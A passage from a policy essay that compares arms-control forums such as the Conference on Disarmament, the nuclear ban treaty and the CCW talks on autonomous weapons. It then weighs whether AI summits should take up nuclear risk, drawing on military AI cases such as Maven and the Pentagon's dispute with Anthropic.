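The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states, and takes every decision by consensus. Its members need consensus on a programme of work before they can begin to negotiate.

In 1996 negotiators had nearly finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests when India blocked it, partly because the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty enters into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it. They include India, which still has not signed, and the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified.

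Since then the members of the Conference on Disarmament have completed no treaty. Many of them next wanted to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. For several years China would agree to this only alongside negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. Other members wanted talks on nuclear disarmament. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that covered all of these subjects, but Pakistan stopped them from carrying it out because it feared that a halt in production would preserve India's advantage in nuclear material.

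Sebenius's account suggests that a package like this could have given every member something, but in practice each added subject gave another government a reason to object. Governments may also have used linkage as a polite refusal, since one that dislikes a treaty can ask for another that its rival is sure to reject. Outsiders can't easily tell this tactic from a sincere wish for a trade. The governments that wanted to keep producing nuclear material gained from the delay.

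AI has recently caused a similar problem in another consensus body. In 2026 many governments wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, which discusses disarmament but doesn't negotiate treaties, to agree on recommendations about emerging technologies. *Just Security* reports that because the United States opposed that agenda item, the commission couldn't hold a formal session and could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Russia later suggested holding talks on military AI in the same commission, a proposal the *Just Security* article described as perhaps "mischievous".

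### Humanitarian conferences and the ban treaty

By 2013 many governments without nuclear weapons had lost patience with these forums. Norway invited them to Oslo that March to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people, crops and hospitals. Mexico and Austria held further conferences in 2014. The organisers had changed the subject from deterrence, where nuclear-armed states claim special expertise, to relief work, where the Red Cross and health ministries had more to contribute.

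The new way of presenting the subject attracted 127 governments to Oslo and 158 to the last conference, in Vienna. The P5 all stayed away from Oslo, arguing that the meeting would distract from more practical steps. The United States, Britain, India and Pakistan all attended in Vienna, so the change did bring some nuclear-armed states into the discussions for a time.

The supporters then went from discussing the consequences of nuclear weapons to seeking a ban, and they moved to the UN General Assembly, where no single country could block them. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations in 2017. So did Norway, a NATO member. Its previous government had held a conference that helped start the work towards a treaty, but its new government did not want one. The negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) that July by 122 votes to 1.

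The supporters gained a legal ban that they could never have obtained by consensus. Countries threatened by other countries' nuclear weapons also gained a forum of their own, where nobody can silence them. But the nuclear-armed states have not given up any warheads because of the treaty. It may still influence them slowly, through public opinion or banks that refuse to finance weapons makers, though that influence is hard to separate from everything else that affects their decisions.

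### Autonomous weapons

The most recent case concerns AI directly. Since 2014, governments have been discussing weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 members can add a protocol, or supplementary agreement, on each new kind of weapon.

The structure of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons seems well suited to adding issues. In 1995 its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are different because Russia, the United States and other military powers are already developing them and expect them to be useful.

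At the review conference in 2021, the members could agree only to continue their expert talks for another year, with ten days of meetings, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which meant the result could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported the same day that diplomats doubted whether governments would agree on rules.

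Supporters of an AI weapons treaty entered the November 2026 CCW review conference with a large majority, but in the CCW that majority could not overrule a single opponent. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a compromise from the Peruvian ambassador, who wanted fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. It also reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants such a treaty.

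#### The dispute over observers

Members had to deal with a Russian complaint about observers before they could discuss weapons. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Any member could block an agenda by objecting. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, writes that both meetings ended without one.

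Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day of the main conference too, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). This was also issue linkage, because Russia made its consent to talks on weapons depend on who could criticise its war. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that some states had held up earlier meetings by disputing the rules of procedure or blocking observers, and suggests that this was why nobody seemed willing to chair the conference.

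#### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Once the members got to the mandate, they gradually weakened it, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the draft protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it turned into an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.

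At about two on Saturday morning, the text still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The experts now have until 2028 to produce a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Both countries can still develop autonomous weapons and veto the next stage.

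The result was mostly a failure, but the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the agreement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

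The treaty's supporters had done roughly what C does in the worked example when it proposes a weaker clause. Each concession made the text less burdensome for Russia but also less useful to its supporters. They had to remove almost everything the text might have required Russia to do before Russia would accept it.

### Moving the issue to another forum

After such a result, the losing side often looks for a body with more convenient rules or members, which scholars call forum shifting. Australia did this with the test ban in 1996, and supporters of the TPNW did it twenty years later.

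The best-known examples also began with the CCW. When its members agreed to only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. They had a treaty ready to sign in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, and governments adopted the resulting treaty in 2008. Campaigners have wanted for years to do the same for autonomous weapons. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, called in 2021 for a response like the one that produced those two treaties. In November 2026 the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, as Løvold reported.

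The landmine treaty almost ended legal trade in the mines, even among countries that never joined, and many of those countries stopped making them. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out, and a ban can be hard to keep in a crisis when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it. After Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they wanted mines for their own defence.

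Just Security explains that many military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW because they can block any result there, which they could not do in the General Assembly. It also suggests that a promise to decide by consensus might make Russia and the United States more willing to join a new UN process on military AI. That promise might well bring them in, but it would also give them the same veto they used in November.

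Each new forum also needs diplomats. Large foreign ministries can send specialists to every one, while a small country may have one person in Geneva covering several subjects. *Just Security* warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyberattacks and space.

### What differed between the cases

The table compares three features that might explain the results.

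| Talks | Who could block | Main holders of the weapons or material | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Each of three governments | Present | Tests that others could detect | Treaty within two weeks |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Any participant, but only for the communiqué | Present, until Russia left | Protection of mostly civilian material | Material removed or better guarded |
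| Conference on Disarmament | Any of 65 members | Present | Several linked subjects | No treaty since 1996 |
| TPNW | Nobody, because a majority could decide | Absent | Complete ban | Treaty without nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous weapons | Any of 128 members | Present | One kind of weapon | More talks until 2028 |

The consensus rule, which campaigners tend to blame, clearly mattered in November 2026. But it can't fully explain the outcome, because each of the three governments in 1963 could also have refused.

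The number of governments with a veto probably matters more. If each government independently had a 2% chance of blocking a proposal, three governments would all accept it 94% of the time, 65 would 27% of the time, and 128 would 8% of the time. The real decline is less steep because governments don't decide independently, and most follow allies or have no strong view. But each added member may bring a new dispute, as even the European Union's presence as an observer did in the CCW.

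Governments that own the weapons under discussion usually weaken any text they help negotiate, but a text negotiated without them applies to no government that has the weapons. The Nuclear Security Summits partly avoided this problem. Their participants agreed on a mild communiqué and let smaller groups promise more in joint commitments called "gift baskets", which a reluctant government could neither weaken nor block.

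A narrow subject helped in 1963 and in 2010, but it was not enough in the talks on autonomous weapons, which also dealt with only one kind of weapon. Success seems to depend on how much the governments that could block an agreement would have to give up. The nuclear powers could stop testing in the open air because they could continue underground. They could support better security at civilian reactors because their warheads were kept elsewhere. Russia and the United States have found no such substitute for autonomous weapons.

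Five well-known cases can't prove any of this, because relations between the governments changed at the same time as the agendas. The 1963 treaty came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both sides, and the 2026 conference took place while Russia was at war in Europe. A narrower mandate might have failed in November anyway.

### Where the comparison with AI summits breaks down

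An AI summit has no formal consensus rule like that of the CCW. Sixty states signed the Paris statement in 2025 even though the United States and Britain did not. In the worked example, A's refusal ends the testing deal for everyone, but at an AI summit B and C could go ahead without A. However, a promise about testing models loses much of its value if the country with the best models has not made it.

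Hosts of AI summits can choose whom to invite as well as which issues to discuss, while the president of a Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) conference has to work with all 128 members and a fixed set of procedures.

Another difference is that private companies build the most capable AI models, whereas governments owned every nuclear weapon and test site in 1963. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still control the agenda, the negotiations and the resulting voluntary commitments, even when companies appear to take part as equals. If so, including companies would not help much when governments refuse to discuss a subject. Companies could help governments agree on a trade, though, because they can offer things that diplomats in earlier talks did not have, such as early access to a model for another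 country's testers.

However, the officials who attend AI summits may be the wrong ones to discuss nuclear risk. Governments often send technology or communications ministers, who have no authority over nuclear forces. If even a Russian arms-control delegation could lack instructions to use the word "negotiate", a technology minister is unlikely to have instructions on early-warning software.

AI safety summits would also have more trouble finding a part of the problem that outsiders can check. The 1963 test ban succeeded because governments limited it to explosions that everyone could detect and left out underground tests. At the Nuclear Security Summits, a country could fly its uranium out and show that it was gone. Software inside a nuclear command system is more like the underground tests, which were harder to detect.

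Finally, all five cases took place among people who were already discussing weapons or weapons material. Natorski describes how many international bodies have added AI to their existing agendas, which is how the subject reached the disarmament forums. None of the five cases did the reverse, which would be adding nuclear weapons to a meeting about a mostly civilian technology.

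## Should AI summits take up nuclear risk?

Many people have argued about parts of this question, but few have addressed it directly. The best-developed arguments for including nuclear risk come from critics who think "AI safety" should cover military systems. No published author seems to have made a full case for keeping nuclear weapons off an AI summit's agenda, so anyone who wants to test that case has to assemble it from related debates, such as whether AI belongs in nuclear talks.

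### Severity

A nuclear war could kill more people than almost anything else AI might help cause. Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years at most. They described six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces could make such a catastrophe more likely. They also noted that researchers who study global catastrophes had paid little attention to military AI and had concentrated on more advanced systems that might exist later. Britain's agenda for the first summit also paid little attention to military AI.

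One expert in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* called for treaties, as an urgent priority, to restrict military and other uses of AI that threaten life "on a massive scale". Those uses would clearly include AI in nuclear command.

However, Maas and colleagues compared nuclear weapons only with drone swarms, not with the engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI that Britain wanted the summits to address. So their work doesn't show that nuclear war deserves summit time more than those risks do.

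A host also needs to know whether a summit can reduce the danger, because the value of the talks depends on that as well as on severity. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and a day of summit talks would lower its chance by one in a million. The talks would save 100 lives on average. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill a million people, but a day spent on it with AI developers would lower its chance by one in a thousand. That day would save 1,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the nuclear talks.

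The argument is weakest for nuclear misuse, which is the easiest nuclear risk for a summit to discuss. Maas and colleagues cite an older definition of global catastrophe, from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that might exclude an act of nuclear terrorism killing 10,000 people.

### Civilian models in military systems

When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, its officers chose targets with the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that included a commercial language model. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, though many officers were working at once.

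Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. An officer selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can then order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

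Anthropic's Claude became part of this after the company partnered with Palantir in November 2024. A language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns in thousands of detections. In the Iran war, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, according to press reports collected by The Decoder.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not know what role Claude played in the attack on the school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes human error as the most likely cause, because American intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had become a school.

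All of this was conventional war, but Maven also has a less direct link to nuclear weapons. It is central to a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of the five lines of effort in the strategy behind this plan is to integrate the nuclear command system, NC3. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions proposals to use commercial systems in future NC3. There is no public evidence that Claude or any other language model has informed a nuclear decision through Maven.

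#### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that frontier models were "not reliable enough" for such weapons, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about defending against a nuclear attack. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives conflicting accounts of a similar exchange. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack,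 while people familiar with the company's view said Anthropic had made an offer on missile defence. Michael traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

A missile shield can unsettle deterrence in the same way as better tracking of missiles, by making a rival doubt that it could retaliate.

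The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, so military contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. An appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month, Michael said that Maven had already switched to other models and that officers there preferred OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

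One company's refusal therefore led the military to switch models rather than stop using one. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable wanted AI companies to set voluntary red lines against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such a red line would do little if a competitor were willing to cross it, which is a reason to discuss it at a meeting that all the main developers attend.

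#### Critics of a civilian-only view of safety

Several authors object to a definition of AI safety that leaves out war. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, calls the AI safety conversation "silent on arguably the most high-stake risks". It also points out that developers do not keep their commercial models separate from those that armed forces use.

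Bree Megivern made the same complaint about the 2024 Seoul summit in a piece for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint. She called military AI the "elephant in the room" and argued that the summits' other work on safety would be ineffective without rules for it. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta criticise many governments for treating military AI as separate from civilian AI, although companies build both from the same general-purpose models and sell to both markets.

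These critics are mostly concerned with conventional war. Megivern and the AI Now Institute both cite Lavender, a system Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Joris and colleagues want military talks to borrow more from civilian AI rules and human rights law, a change that would not require an AI summit to discuss weapons. Using these critics' arguments to support a session on nuclear risk goes further than they did.

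Civilian and military AI share technology, so when developers make a model more accurate and harder to hack, the military gets a better model too. A defender of the civilian agenda could argue that this makes the extra session unnecessary, which is partly right, especially for cybersecurity. But the AI Now Institute argues that a system's safety depends on its specific use, so nobody can judge it in the abstract. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand may be excellent for office work but unacceptable in a warning centre.

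AI can also create risks without a military contract. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. If someone tried the same with missile submarines, nuclear stability would depend partly on the developer's ordinary safeguards, which no disarmament forum supervises.

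### Attendance

A military forum can discuss nuclear risk without the governments and companies that matter most. Joris and colleagues noted that the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies that sell to armed forces took no active part in the UN's informal exchange on military AI in June 2026. By contrast, the leading developers attend the AI summits, and the United States and China both endorsed declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi.

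No named author appears to have argued at length that this makes summits the right place to discuss nuclear risk, but Ciaran Martin made a similar, more general point. Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he praised Rishi Sunak for inviting China, arguing that no global set of rules would be "worthy of the name without Beijing's signature".

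The problem with this argument is that governments decide whether to attend a summit partly based on its agenda. If the United States avoids UN talks because it dislikes the subject, it may also avoid an AI summit that takes it up. It could also attend but sign nothing, as China did at the 2024 military AI summit (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). AI summits might therefore lose their advantage as soon as a host put nuclear risk on the agenda.

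The presence of AI companies is a better reason for summits to take up nuclear risk than the presence of governments. Joris and colleagues criticize the official talks in Geneva for focusing almost exclusively on states, although private firms build the models, run the cloud services and maintain the software. OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Unlike most diplomats, their engineers know how often a model gives different answers to the same question. But contracts may limit what they can say, and after Anthropic's experience a supplier might be reluctant to tell foreign ministers that its customer is using a model unwisely.

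The attendance argument works well for nuclear misuse, because all the governments present have an interest in stopping terrorists and the AI companies control the safeguards on their models.

### Competence and secrecy

An obvious objection is that technology ministers do not run nuclear forces, and the officers who do cannot describe their systems to foreigners. No one seems to have made this objection at length about AI summits, but participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described the underlying problem. They said that policymakers often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them, and that AI developers did not know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

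In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a concern beyond wasted time. They accuse AI companies and safety groups of "safety revisionism", keeping words such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while dropping the strict methods behind them. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much harm it will accept, and engineers then test whether a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field, proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000.

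If they are right, an AI summit might do harm by recommending its usual tests for nuclear systems. A defence ministry could then say that a warning tool had passed an internationally recognised AI safety evaluation, even if it would have failed an ordinary military one. Their argument is therefore one of the better reasons to keep AI summits away from NC3, even though they want military systems at the centre of AI safety.

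Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of expertise. They argue that arms-control specialists are unprepared for AI and that AI researchers must take a leading role in preparing them. They cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts told the two apart with a detector that measured their neutron emissions. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

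This is a good reply to the claim that AI specialists have nothing to offer, but a weaker defence of summits. A two-day meeting of ministers is poorly suited to inventing a detector, though it could bring together people who would keep working afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists lists recurring dialogue between developers, national laboratories and military operators among its options for policymakers.

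A summit would be foolish to try to judge the safety of a particular country's warning system. Secrecy matters less for general questions, such as whether tired people trust a machine too much.

### The cost to the main agenda

A session on nuclear weapons might damage the rest of the summit. Governments could start arguing about deterrence, disarmament or the war in Ukraine, and a government that felt attacked in these arguments might withdraw its support for work on dangerous AI models.

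The closest published argument is about the reverse case, bringing AI into nuclear talks. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024), nuclear policy researcher Lindsay Rand warned that the topic could divert attention from other problems in already difficult talks or become tied to old disputes. For example, a country might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until a rival gave up certain missiles. She also feared that vague talk about how AI will revolutionise warfare would make governments more anxious and encourage an arms race.

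Rand was trying to protect nuclear diplomacy. Nuclear disputes would do less damage at an AI summit, which has no treaty negotiations to derail, but the mechanism she described works there too. A state that can hold up discussion of AI in nuclear talks by asking for missile cuts can hold up discussion of AI testing at a summit the same way.

Martin's view of Bletchley suggests a different objection. He considered the risks of AI "largely separate challenges" that compete for limited effort, and he included human control of military AI among them. On this view, a summit that took up every serious danger would address none of them well. He also recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while criminals and spies exploited ordinary software flaws every day.

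Nuclear risk would compete with other topics for summit time. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that more than 100 civil society groups had complained in an open letter that the Bletchley summit left out workers. These groups would be unlikely to welcome a nuclear session that replaced one on jobs.

Chaudhry and Klein (2023) offer the best answer to Martin in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Future of Life Institute shortly after the first summit. They argued that rules for AI in nuclear systems would not be enough, because disinformation and cyberattacks that might set off a nuclear crisis can come from models built for civilian use. So they also wanted governments to audit and license those models. If they are right, governments can't fully separate nuclear stability from the safety of commercial AI.

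That answer works for cyberattacks and faked videos but not for a dispute over the number of warheads, where Martin seems right that the problems are separate.

How much the main agenda could lose also depends on how much it is achieving. According to RUSI, organisers of the Paris summit moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room, and speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction in the opening address. Neither had anything to do with nuclear weapons. A host with a promising deal on model testing has more to lose than one whose agenda is trade fairs and investment announcements.

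As a rough break-even calculation, suppose a major power's presence accounts for half the value of a summit's main work, and a nuclear session would add 5% to that value. The session would be worth holding only if the chance of driving that power away was below 10%. The host could avoid this risk if it found a version of the subject that added as much value but offended nobody.

### Duplication

Governments already discuss AI and nuclear weapons in the First Committee, at REAIM, at treaty conferences and in private, and small foreign ministries are struggling to keep up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* lists a "crowded summit landscape" among the difficulties the AI summits face, and recommends giving the series a more formal structure. This crowding could easily be used as an argument against adding nuclear risk to the summits' agenda, though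 no named author appears to have done so.

Adding a subject to an existing summit is easier than creating a new forum, since the delegates are coming anyway. A government that takes the subject seriously would still need to send a nuclear expert and agree its position with the defence ministry beforehand.

Whether an AI summit on nuclear risk would duplicate other forums depends on what those forums achieve. Joris and colleagues counted thirteen sessions over the three days in Geneva, on topics from definitions to nuclear powers and cyber operations. Organisers gave a single hour to existing and proposed rules. By the end, Joris and colleagues wrote, "more questions were open than closed". It would be a waste for an AI summit to repeat this general discussion instead of dealing with a question the disarmament bodies had not reached.

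Rand prefers a dedicated technical forum, modelled on the expert group for autonomous weapons, whose results could later inform high-level talks. That model is somewhat less appealing now than when she wrote in 2024, because the group has struggled to agree on anything. Her advice on what to discuss has held up better. She suggested starting with narrow uses, such as AI that analyses satellite images to check treaty compliance, and leaving nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) until later.

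With many forums, there is also a danger that each will leave the subject to the others. If AI summits leave military AI to REAIM, as Britain did at Bletchley, and diplomats at REAIM leave frontier models to the AI summits, the use of those models in military systems may go undiscussed at both. This becomes more likely as frontier models and military AI merge.

### A promise that governments have already made

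A summit declaration that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons might be an empty gesture that lets ministers claim progress. The United States and China have already affirmed this principle, and Britain and France have promised more.

This objection is also mostly a reconstruction. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* gives it some support by contrasting nuclear weapons with other autonomous weapons, where automation can give an army a decisive advantage and governments have little incentive to hold back. A promise about nuclear launch is easier to obtain because governments give up so little by making it. Peter W. Singer's doubts that any leader would hand over the launch decision also support the objection.

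But the existing promises do not cover everyone. Russia and India both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and it would be new for them to accept even the narrow sentence from Lima in a summit text. A summit would do less to bring in Pakistan, which did not endorse that declaration.

A broader group might also agree only to weaker wording than the Western pledge of 2022. If a summit declaration said only that a person should be "involved", a government could later cite this newer and more widely supported text instead of the pledge, and the declaration would then have done more harm than good.

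The objection is very weak when applied to nuclear misuse or to AI-assisted cyberattacks on warning networks, because no summit has produced a promise about either.

### How the answer changes with the kind of risk

The table gives a judgement of how much each argument weighs for each of the four meanings of nuclear risk. The first three rows list arguments for including nuclear risk in the summits, and the other four list arguments against.

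| Argument | Nuclear misuse | AI inside NC3 | AI outside NC3 | Nuclear war with or without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Shared technology | Strong | Uncertain | Strong for general-purpose models | None |
| Attendance | Strong | Moderate | Strong for developers | Weak |
| Competence and secrecy | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Cost to main agenda | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
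| Duplication | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Promises already made | Weak | Strong for launch, weak for warning and advice | Weak | Moderate |

The column for AI outside NC3 is the hardest to fill in because it combines two different problems. The first is general-purpose models that can find flaws in software or produce a convincing fake speech. An AI summit can contribute something here, since developers can test and restrict these models. The second is systems that track submarines. A summit can contribute very little on these, because they rely on military sensors and their owners regard them as an advantage worth keeping.

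Within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a summit would have little to negotiate about the use of AI to launch weapons. Governments do disagree about using AI for warning and advice, but those uses involve the secrets they guard most closely.

The only substantial argument for AI summits to discuss nuclear war in general is its severity, which would be an equally good reason to discuss it at a climate conference.

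### The facts behind the disagreement

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe, but much of it is about factual questions that people could at least partly answer.

The answer depends partly on how closely commercial models are connected to nuclear command. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, CSIS reports, so the network around them is likely to grow. If Pentagon officials connect that network to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as they propose in their strategy, a civilian-only definition of AI safety will be much harder to defend. If they keep the two strictly separate, the critics' argument will remain mostly about conventional war. Outsiders may learn something about the connection from contracts and budgets, but probably not its details.

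It is also unclear how the United States, China and Russia would react to a nuclear item. People on each side of the debate tend to assume the answer that suits them. A host could privately show each government a draft sentence and ask for its reaction before publishing the agenda. Governments might respond very differently to a sentence on terrorists than to one on warning systems.

The case for adding nuclear risk to AI summits also depends on whether the disarmament forums make progress on their own. Substantial agreement at the REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, just before the AI summit in Geneva, would strengthen the argument that AI summits would duplicate those forums' work. A boycott by the largest military powers would weaken that argument, but it would also suggest that those powers dislike the subject in any forum.

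The last question is technical and has received the least attention. Nobody has shown how well a developer's ordinary safety tests predict a model's behaviour after a military contractor has modified it, connected it to other software and given it to an officer under pressure. If the tests predict it well, summits can reduce nuclear risk by continuing to work on civilian AI safety. Otherwise, a model could pass every test the summits have encouraged and still mislead a government in a crisis. Researchers could investigate this with invented data and volunteer officers, without access to a real command system.

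## What could an AI summit agree on nuclear risk?

A summit host could ask governments to agree to anything from a single sentence on human control to a limit on the software in their warning centres. The easiest measures would place almost no burden on the nuclear-armed states, but the hardest would require them to accept rules that nobody knows how to check. Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to look for such measures. Its hypothesis, which is still unconfirmed, is that governments might find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions.

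### A sentence on human control

At a minimum, a summit could agree that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A more useful agreement would also cover the warnings and advice that leaders rely on.

Each of the P5 has now endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons in writing, but they have never done so jointly. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to Nobel laureates, lists two recent statements. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Russia reported in May that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Russia's wording is vague, but a Swiss drafter could cite it when negotiating with Moscow.

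Some resistance might come from governments without nuclear weapons. The United States dropped a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking supporters. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had questioned the principle, worrying in private that it might legitimise a nuclear strike as long as a person ordered it. A drafter could add that nothing in the text endorses the use of nuclear weapons.

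Outsiders could check who had endorsed the sentence, but not whether anyone was obeying it.

### A chapter in the scientific report

Governments could ask for the next International AI Safety Report to include a chapter on AI in nuclear decisions. The experts who write the report control its content, so they would have to agree to add the chapter. Readers could check the chapter's claims against the studies it cites.

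The UN's scientific panel could not easily do this job, because its mandate covers only non-military matters. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican, supports the panel and calls for a treaty on AI in nuclear command, but does not mention that the panel's mandate excludes that subject.

The writers would find more evidence about people than about command systems, and some of it is contradictory. In 2023 Saltini reported on two tabletop exercises with experts from the P5 countries. Many participants chose traditional systems over AI, even for data analysis. Others, particularly younger ones, tended to trust the AI, and leaders seemed more willing to take its advice when it matched what they already believed. Saltini gave no figures, and models were much weaker then, so a chapter could usefully describe the experiments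 researchers should run now.

A vague chapter could do harm by making every use of AI sound equally dangerous. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable divided nuclear work into eight functions, from weapons research and maintenance to planning and the direction of forces, and thought the risk varied greatly by function. A chapter arranged by function would help ministers more than a general verdict on AI.

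### A technical session for the disarmament bodies

A host could also invite developers to explain to diplomats and military officers how models fail, and then send the First Committee and REAIM a written summary, which no government would have to approve. If the Geneva summit did this in June 2027, the First Committee could have the summary when it meets that October.

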